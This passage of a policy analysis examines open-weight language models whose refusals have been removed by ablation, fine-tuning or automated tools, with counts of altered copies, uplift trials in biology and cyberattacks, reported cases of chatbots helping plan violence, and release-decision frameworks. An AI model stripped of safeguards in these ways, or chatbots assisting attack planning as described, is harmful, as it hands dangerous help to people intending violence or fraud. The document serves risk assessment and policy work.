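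Many modified models can run on ordinary hardware. About 41% of the entries 10a Labs found had 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Sokhansanj's data, which run to September 2025, the most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the modified models came in a file format designed for consumer machines.

This arrangement changes the threat model. If each of n skilled people has a chance q of publishing an altered version of a given model, and they decide independently, then

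chance of at least one public copy = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 1,000 such people and a chance of only 1% each, the probability that at least one acts is 0.99996. It therefore hardly helps a developer that most skilled people don't want to alter a model if a few do. For the same reason, the first altered copy of a model matters much more than the tenth. Altered copies also appear quickly and for many models. The creator of the automated tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release, and 10a Labs found one account that had altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

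The automated tool also provides the best available evidence on whether no-training interventions widen the group of people who alter models. Makers published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before it came into use, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, so new makers arrived about three times as fast as before.

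The tool explains only part of this increase. It accounted for 54% of the newly altered models in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other or unidentified methods, also well above the earlier average. New open-weight models kept appearing during the same months, and interest in altering them may have been growing anyway. 10a Labs also counted accounts without establishing who held them, so some of the new makers may have been able to fine-tune a model but found the tool more convenient. Still, the rate at which new makers appeared tripled, which is hard to explain if the tool only saved time for people who were already altering models.

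Refusal ablation now seems to be the most common method. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that researchers at a counterterrorism centre found more ablated models on the main hosting site than models altered in other ways. But fine-tuned copies were circulating long before the automated tool, and non-experts could download those just as easily. For popular models, then, no-training methods probably just make altered copies appear sooner and in more versions, since at least one would have appeared anyway. They may make more difference for less popular models, which perhaps nobody would have bothered to fine-tune.

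### Counting the copies

Published counts of modified copies range from about 6,000 to 12,000, and they don't form a simple trend because the researchers counted different things. The counts come from Sokhansanj, 10a Labs, NPR, the cybercrime study *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), and Stokel-Walker's 2026 report in the newsletter *Transformer*. All five concern the same hosting site.

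| Source | Counted up to | What the count includes | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | About March 2025 | Models that software identified as uncensored, out of more than 700,000 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models with labels that suggest missing safeguards, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 3,471 altered models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 mergers with other models and 178 datasets | 12,360 |
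| NPR | May 2026 | Ablated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three common labels for missing safeguards | Over 6,500 |

NPR gives the clearest sign of growth, comparing its figure with about 600 ablated models in 2024. 10a Labs' figure of 3,471 is probably the most useful measure of the variety available, because it excludes repackaged copies. But an automatic classifier sorted the entries, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

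A label doesn't guarantee that a copy will do what its maker promises. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five original ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the originals with 19.2%. An automatic judge classified the replies. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them and agreed with the judge on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases. Modified models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as versions with 70 billion, but compliance rates don't measure the quality of the answers.

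### Downloads, people and misuse

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the modified models in his collection, not much more than the 38.4 million that a single unmodified model with 7 billion parameters had at the time. The automated tool's creator told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in the tool's popularity.

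Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which would come to about 179 million in total. This figure is less useful because they probably counted some models from which nobody had removed anything. The most downloaded entry on their list, with 20 million downloads, has the same name as a developer's original base model.

There are fewer people than downloads, but we don't know how many fewer because the hosting site doesn't publish downloads per user. A person who tries a model on a second computer downloads it again, and a program that starts on a newly rented server may do the same. The total also includes downloads by researchers, such as the 20 modified models Sokhansanj downloaded for his tests. Other errors make the total too low. The site had no download figures for 837 of the models in his collection, and its counter doesn't include copies that people share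 privately, get from other sites or use through a hosted service.

The step from people to misuse is even less certain. As a rough formula,

people who misuse a copy = downloads ÷ downloads per person × share of people who misuse it

The number of people behind the downloads and the share of them with harmful plans are both unknown. If a million downloads came from 100,000 people and one in 1,000 of them had harmful plans, that would be 100 people. If the downloads came from 500,000 people and one in 20 had harmful plans, it would be 25,000.

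People have many ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security testers need one that will discuss attacks, and novelists may want one that will write a convincing villain. Researchers who study refusal, such as Fafuła, need altered models for their experiments. Some people are tired of refusals to harmless questions. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks among the legitimate uses, and also includes accounts of people who generated pornography or asked about scams and explosives.

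The programs that people build around these models give some idea of what they use the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on a site where programmers share code. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were for document processing. It also found 92 projects for erotic role-play or stories. The company classified 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, or for content that specifically exploits the missing safeguards. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous.

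The paper put no application in a harmless category, so the second figure shouldn't be read as suspicion of three-quarters of the makers. The first figure describes what people built, and a project abandoned after a weekend counts as much as one with thousands of users. Neither figure measures actual harm, for which there is much less evidence so far.

People published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool, when a popular program for running models at home was making altered copies much easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easy copies are to obtain and run than on how many exist. That is plausible, although AI coding assistants were improving at the same time and would have made any kind of application easier to write.

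### Paying somebody else to run the model

A person who pays for access to an altered model on a company's servers needs neither the skill to alter it nor the memory to run it. Such access was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that resells access to many developers' models.

By early 2026, at least one well-developed business sold access to uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a company that offers 144 models, most of them mainstream, and charges $0.20 per million tokens of input, about the length of several long novels, for its basic uncensored text model. The company had commissioned one of its altered models from a prolific hobbyist. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of that model, so a commercial product also added to the free supply. 10a Labs also found 110 applications that mention a link to a messaging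 service. Some of these let people use an altered model by sending it chat messages, which takes no technical skill.

Hosted access matters most for the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This holds only while nobody with that computing power sells access to an altered version. At the end of August 2026, a start-up announced a commercial model made by removing refusal from a Z.AI flagship model. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, had released the weights earlier that month, only after letting selected security partners evaluate the model and completing its safety tests.

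According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), the start-up says its version keeps the original's reasoning and programming ability. The start-up markets the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Critics included Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release doesn't cover open-weight ones.

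The running costs are unlikely to deter many customers. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a long security exercise that used 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with one leading open-weight model and $1.19 with another. Those prices are for unaltered models, and a small company might charge more, but they are far below the cost of a machine with over a terabyte of memory.

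Hosted access restores some of the control that open weights take away, because the operator can see requests and close accounts. The start-up still excludes text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. An operator might not report a worrying customer, though, because many customers pay for a model that doesn't refuse and some pay for privacy. A cautious criminal might prefer to run a smaller model at home, where no operator can see the requests.

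### What hosting sites allow and remove

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the sites that distribute copies are among the few places where anyone can still intervene. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites could check users' identities and monitor how people use models. The sites currently do fairly little. The main hosting site has a label that warns visitors about content unsuitable for some audiences but leaves the model in place, and Lin and colleagues found it on only 16.52% of the models they identified.

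The site sometimes goes further. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that it had removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, while many other altered models remained. He questions how consistently the site follows its own content policy. A consistent policy would be hard to write. A rule against models advertised for crime is easy to apply, but the maker can evade it by changing only the model's description. A rule against every model with weakened refusal would also remove those that researchers and security testers use.

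Sites that host code face the same difficulty. The site hosting the automated tool told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malicious software because such code is valuable for education and security. This policy allows the site to keep hosting a general tool for removing refusal.

Re-uploading weakens controls as well. Some developers require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading a model, but a copy on another account often has no such requirement, as Sokhansanj points out. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on using the original model often disappear from versions that other people publish. Technical methods can sometimes identify which original a copy came from, or detect a hidden mark in its weights. A determined person can defeat both methods, but they make anonymous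 misuse somewhat harder.

10a Labs sees the supply as most concentrated among the repackagers, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. Removing those accounts would affect more copies than removing the same number of makers. It would also remove many ordinary conversions, which make up all but 6% of the more than 26,000 models that one of the three publishes. Much of the repackaging is automated, so other people could probably take it over.

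After 10a Labs collected its data, one large repackager's account disappeared from the site, along with its 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site or the account holder removed them. It says the models remain available through other copies, which is likely for popular ones, but it published no check of how many survived elsewhere.

Removing altered models from hosting sites doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. It mainly affects casual users who arrive later, and that effect may not last. The creator of the automated tool told NPR he is working to keep it publicly available in case the hosting sites take altered models down.

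## What non-experts achieve with an unrestricted model

People have downloaded altered models millions of times, but a download doesn't show that anyone did something they couldn't do before. To measure human uplift, researchers have to give people a task and compare how well they do it with and without a model.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers recruit people with little experience of a subject and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and ideally the people who mark the results don't know who was in which group. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the models.

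### Trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place at the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones.

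The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Two more successes in the model group would have changed the ratio to 1.18. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

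Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across the trial. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

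The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Written tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In it, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of the accuracies, U, is about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence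 interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracies.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Testing a model without a user can therefore overstate what a non-expert will get out of it.

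On one task, the novices received the key scientific paper at the start. Those with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, with no clear difference between the groups. Zhang and colleagues suspect that access to the paper removed much of the advantage of having a model. The result should be read with some caution because participants accidentally missed part of the instructions for that task.

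The two trials used models from about the same period, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than the models. A model can more easily help someone answer a question than keep cells alive. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, so the Active Site trial doesn't settle whether models help novices with practical work.

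### Trials in cybersecurity

Practical skill matters less in cybersecurity because software can carry out the steps itself. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which the AI Security Institute commissioned to study attackers below expert level. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used capture-the-flag exercises, which are simpler than attacks on real organisations. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that the exercises were hard even with eight hours and chatbots based on the best models of August 2025, but that people with no expertise can now solve all of them in less than an hour if they can install an AI agent.

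In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task. Forty people had eight hours to find weaknesses in a practice network, much like the authorised tests companies use to check their own security. The researchers matched participants in pairs by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. They also ran the agent on its own.

| | People with the agent | People without it | Agent alone |
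|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Mean number of confirmed weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The agent more than doubled the mean score, although the best individual score, 158, came from a participant without it. By itself, the agent found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network but never got further. People helped by deciding which leads to pursue or drop. All the participants had practical experience, so a beginner might do little better than the agent alone.

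*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 novices with 24 experts in a related skill, working out what a finished program does without seeing its original code. It found that models doubled the rate at which novices understood the software and brought them up to expert level, while the experts hardly improved.

### What the trials leave open about altered models

None of these trials compared an open-weight model with an altered copy of it. The models and safeguards in the three most relevant trials were as follows.

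| Trial | Participants | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | A range of models, including closed ones from the same three companies | On |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 experienced testers | An unaltered model from DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models | On, but the team chose a model that seldom interrupted such work |

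Switching off a safety classifier, which is a separate filter, does not remove a model's trained refusal. Even so, refusals don't seem to have held people back much. In the Scale AI trial, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, although software searched for such signs in what they had written and would have missed any trouble they didn't mention. In the formula E = A × C, C was probably already high, so the trials may give a rough idea of what people could achieve with an altered model of similar ability. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, such models now include some that a person can run at home.

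This reasoning is less reliable for openly harmful requests, which models refuse more often than exam questions. Measuring the effect of removing refusal would take a trial with three groups. Suppose hobbyists repair four locks in ten with the internet alone, five in ten with the internet and the original model, and six in ten with the internet and an altered copy. The altered copy has a U of 1.5, but removing refusal accounts for only the increase from five to six, a ratio of 1.2. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

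### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) included altered models in its test but had no human participants. It put nearly 2,500 requests to 27 models and graded the replies. The requests covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight, including two copies modified to remove their trained refusal.

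| Result | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Full refusal, all models | 57% |
| A refusal followed by the requested content anyway | 15% |
| Judged to give usable help beyond an easy web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be doing research | 42% |
| Compliance by the two modified copies | 89% and 100% |

The same request was therefore more than twice as likely to succeed if the user claimed to be a researcher. A person using a modified copy hardly needs a cover story. The averages don't show exactly how much the modification added, because models differed widely. Measuring that would require comparing each copy with its original, which the organisation also tested.

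Each request was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal, so Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum. This is reasonable for the ordinary models, since a persistent user would probably get past some of the refusals. Persistence would make much less difference with the modified copies, which already complied with almost every request. A longer conversation might make their answers more useful, but it could also let errors build up.

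To address the objection that a search engine would provide the same information, the organisation used software to run equivalent searches, collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, and compare that with the model's reply. For weapons such as explosives and chemical or biological agents, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results.

"At least one" is a generous criterion because it gets easier to meet as the number of questions grows. If each answer had a 5% chance of going beyond the search results, a model that answered 20 questions would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. The comparison also measures only the information in the answers, not what anyone could do with it. A grader may recognise a useful answer that a novice would misunderstand or be unable to tell from a wrong one.

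### Documented misuse

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had also recorded more than 30 real cases in which people got practical help from AI with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published total combines different kinds of model, so it doesn't show how many cases involved altered open-weight models. A link to a death also doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

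The better-known cases involve ordinary chatbots:

- In February 2026 a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people, as IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports. The attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, OpenAI did not contact the local police, although its safety team had recommended doing so.
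- Finnish court records show that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*.
- In 2021 British police arrested a man with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a companion chatbot.

There is much less evidence about altered models. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists online, reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. The person claimed only to have done research, and "uncensored" could mean a hosted service rather than an altered model on their own computer.

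The known cases therefore include no confirmed attack with an altered open-weight model, but this does not prove that such models are harmless. Far more people use ordinary chatbots, so one would expect most cases to involve them. Cases with local models are also harder to detect, because no company has a record of the conversation. For example, if investigators discovered the use of AI in 60% of cases with a hosted chatbot and 10% of those with a local model, they would find 30 out of 50 hosted cases and one out of 10 local cases.

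Many attackers may also see no reason to look for an altered model. According to the SOFX article, eight of ten chatbots helped plan violence in tests that simulated teenage users. Claude, the only one that reliably discouraged the plans, refused in just 68% of its replies.

Violence is also a small part of misuse. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-generated scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images well documented, but say there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. These harms require little expertise and no unusual materials, so a person may need only a model that doesn't refuse.

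### The dispute over bottlenecks

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that AI mainly makes terrorists more efficient rather than giving them new abilities. It can speed up propaganda, translation and research on possible targets, but terrorists could already do all of these. Weapons, however, require more than information. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has still not shown a serious ability to use them.

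Glazzard and colleagues also warn against repeating earlier false alarms. In 2009, political leaders were warning of devastating terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists instead used knives and vehicles, which are cheap, familiar and easy to obtain.

The trials partly support this view. Novices in the Active Site trial struggled with practical work even though they had good models and the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to find. Judging answers is another obstacle. In the Scale AI trial, when novices using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Even experienced people had similar difficulties in the cybersecurity trial. One participant accepted the agent's conclusion that there was no way forward and stopped.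 Another got a similar answer, told the agent to look more widely, and then reached the internal network.

But these obstacles differ greatly from one harm to another. A scam takes no laboratory skill, and an agent that runs its own programs can replace some of the skill needed for a cyberattack. The tools in RAND's exercises have also changed so much in a year that the historical record is a weak guide to them.

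Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with most of the sceptics' reasoning but thinks it makes altered models more worrying. If terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, he argues, then a model without refusals on a private computer suits them well. It needs no account, and no company can read the conversations or withdraw access. Glazzard and colleagues themselves suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI, and a local model removes much of the risk of being watched.

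Hadley's reply explains well why such a person might choose an altered model over an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would achieve more with it. Privacy doesn't give them materials or laboratory skill, and a model that fits on a home computer is usually weaker than the hosted ones. The altered model's mistakes may also be harder to notice if it expresses less doubt, as the ablated models that Fafuła tested did.

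Other analysts expect gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will rely on commercial and open tools, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think that AI makes the more likely kinds of terrorist activity only moderately more severe, but that small gains in efficiency can add up over time.

Hadley makes a similar point about individuals: he thinks the debate focuses too much on whether a model reveals one decisive piece of information. Over a long conversation, a model may instead correct a user's small mistakes, settle their doubts and treat their violent plan as worth pursuing. The man at Windsor Castle discussed his plan with a chatbot, though he didn't need it to teach him how to use a crossbow. Uplift trials can't measure this influence because the researchers choose the task and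 the participants have already agreed to attempt it.

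## Whether release decisions should take these changes into account

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to decide beforehand how much it matters that people will alter them. There are four main positions:

- Assume that people will remove the safeguards, and judge what the model can do without them.
- Also test no-training interventions separately, because they affect how many people can misuse the model.
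- Judge only the marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to the models people can already get.
- Release the weights for the sake of the benefits, and act against misuse where it occurs.

Developers who explain their decisions often combine several of these.

### Judging the model without its safeguards

When OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that its safeguards would fail. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. After the worst-case training experiment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly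 advance open models' abilities in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model nearly matched the specially trained gpt-oss.

This approach sets compliance to 1 in the formula E = A × C, so the model is judged by its accuracy. It works whatever method people use, including methods not yet invented. Tse and colleagues also say that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because filters and bans can reduce some of the risk of a hosted model.

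It is hard to find out how capable somebody else could make the model. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Two months later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

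Anyone running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate what Z.AI's own engineers achieved by August. Few attackers have such engineers or that much computing power. Still, although OpenAI's extra training had added little to gpt-oss's cybersecurity ability, GLM's gains show that other models can have much more room to improve. A worst-case result shows only the most capability that one team managed to get from a model with its methods and budget.

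### When a fine-tuning test makes a steering test redundant

Let F be the greatest dangerous capability that fine-tuning can bring out of a model, and N the greatest that no-training interventions can. Then

worst case = the larger of F and N

If N never exceeds F, a developer who has measured F learns nothing more about the worst case by measuring N.

The evidence mostly supports this argument, because refusal ablation does not improve accuracy and the best form of steering recovered hidden skills only as well as fine-tuning did. Decoding changes, such as longer reasoning and repeated attempts, also work on fine-tuned models, so a developer should include them in its fine-tuning test.

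This argument holds only if the fine-tuning test is good. In the comparison by Dombrowski and colleagues, short fine-tuning runs left models less compliant and more damaged than ablation did. A developer who relied on such runs would have underestimated F and missed a higher N.

Release decisions should also take these changes into account if the case for release depends on a safeguard holding. If a developer reports that its model still refuses after thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, that is little evidence that the model would withstand ablation, which has defeated defences built against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet understands in general which attacks a developer must try and which are redundant. Tse and colleagues therefore want worst-case analysis to cover steering, direct editing, pruning, quantization and merging as well as fine-tuning. A developer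 who assumes that refusal will fail needs all these tests much less than one who claims that it will hold.

Many developers publish no fine-tuning test that could make a steering test redundant. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Six of them mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only gpt-oss reported a tampering test, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. (A developer may of course do things it doesn't report.)

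At least one more developer has since published such a test. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its two Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyberattacks. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports no new uplift and results comparable to those of existing open-weight models, but gives no scores.

For a developer who would otherwise test nothing, ablation is a reasonable minimum that takes few resources. But it would miss any skill that further training could add, and further training added a great deal of skill to GLM-5.2. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sensibly suggests weighing what a test reveals against its burden, and choosing the less burdensome of two equally effective tests.

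### Counting people as well as capability

The worst case also leaves out how many people can reach it. A rough estimate of the harm from a release is

expected harm = sum over kinds of actor of (number × chance of misuse × uplift × harm per success)

The number is how many of them can get a version that doesn't refuse. The chance of misuse is the chance that one of them attempts something seriously harmful in a year. Uplift is how much the model raises the chance that the attempt succeeds. The figures below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

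| Actor | Number | Chance of misuse | Uplift | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, if removing refusal is hard | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Ordinary users, if removing refusal is easy | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 20 |
| Skilled developers | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 8 |
| Professional teams | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 25 |
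| Well-resourced actors | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 25 |

Total expected harm is 59 if removing refusal is hard and 78 if it is easy, an increase of about a third, even though the most dangerous thing anyone can do with the model is the same. A fine-tuning test would give the same result in both cases.

But the increase depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model raises ordinary users' chance of success by only 0.001, the total rises from 58.1 to 60, or about 3%. No trial has measured how much altered models raise this chance, which is the assumption that matters most. The new users may also be less dangerous than the old ones, because the people who most want to use a model for harm will go to the most trouble to get one.

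Ablation may not increase the number of people who can get a modified model, because people share copies. If somebody would have published a fine-tuned copy anyway, as is likely for popular models, 200,000 ordinary users could get it with or without ablation. Ablation would then matter only during the hours or days before the fine-tuned copy appears.

A separate test of no-training interventions is therefore most useful if it measures effort. The developer could record how long it takes to remove refusal from the finished model, what hardware that needs and how good the answers are afterwards. It could also estimate how soon a version of the model will run on a home computer. The developer would learn little from testing only whether the ablated model complies, because ordinary chat models nearly always do after ablation.

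### Hadley's proposals

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism thinks that any developer publishing the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its refusals and then publish the results. He estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the refusals can be removed. If they can, and the model is highly capable, he suggests that a controlled release, or none, may be the proportionate response.

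Hadley also proposes that developers test specifically for terrorist misuse, instead of assuming that tests for cyberattacks and weapons cover it. He says they should measure willingness and uplift separately, using public tests built by specialists in each kind of harm. He also wants duties for hosting sites and for companies that run models for others, which could check customers who use altered models on a large scale. He does not oppose open weights, which he considers among the most valuable developments in AI.

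Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published a test of this kind. He may be right about ablation, but OpenAI and Thinking Machines both trained their models to stop refusing and then published their conclusions about what the models could do. Those conclusions answer much of his question.

His release rule also adds less than it seems to. If refusal can be removed from nearly every ordinary chat model, then "removable and highly capable" means little more than "highly capable", and the developer still has to judge the model without its safeguards. Testing whether refusal can be removed would matter more for a developer who claims to have built it in more deeply. The test could also show whether very large models lose quality when refusal is removed, since Dombrowski and colleagues could not produce a good ablated version of a 405-billion-parameter model. A developer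 can publish the results without explaining how to repeat them.

### Comparing a release with what people already have

Marginal risk is

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Thinking Machines reasoned largely in this way. Inkling was not among the most capable models, people could already download others that were at least as strong in dangerous subjects, and four outside organisations found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make an existing capability easier to use. This is worth checking because two models with the same score can differ greatly in how many people are able to use them.

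The comparison needs an up-to-date baseline, which few evaluations systematically provide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of one that does. UK AISI and CAISI, both government institutes, published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and four days before the planned release of its weights.

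| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes estimated that the network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was built with a route in, so success doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

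Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so removing refusal would probably have changed its scores very little. In effect, the institutes tested what the released model can do when it doesn't refuse. But they reported no attempt to train it further or to remove its safeguards, and they didn't cover biology, where refusal may hide more of a model's capability. A persistent attacker would also have a better chance than one success in ten suggests. If the true chance is 10% per attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

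*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the Kimi K3 results as a sign that people may be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants. That is a fair reading of Kimi K3, but it doesn't apply well to GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced three weeks later with a much higher ExploitBench score.

These three models also show the main weakness of judging only marginal risk. The best open-weight score on this test rose from 24% to 32% and then to 54% in two months. Each developer could compare its model with the previous one and find a limited increase, even though the total more than doubled. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. One remedy would be to compare each release with the best open model from a year earlier as well as the latest one.

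### Releasing openly and acting on misuse afterwards

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, and they let smaller companies and poorer countries build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. They can also help people defend against cyberattacks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, after safeguards kept leading American models from helping. By Z.AI's own count, its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software, and even a fraction of that would be useful.

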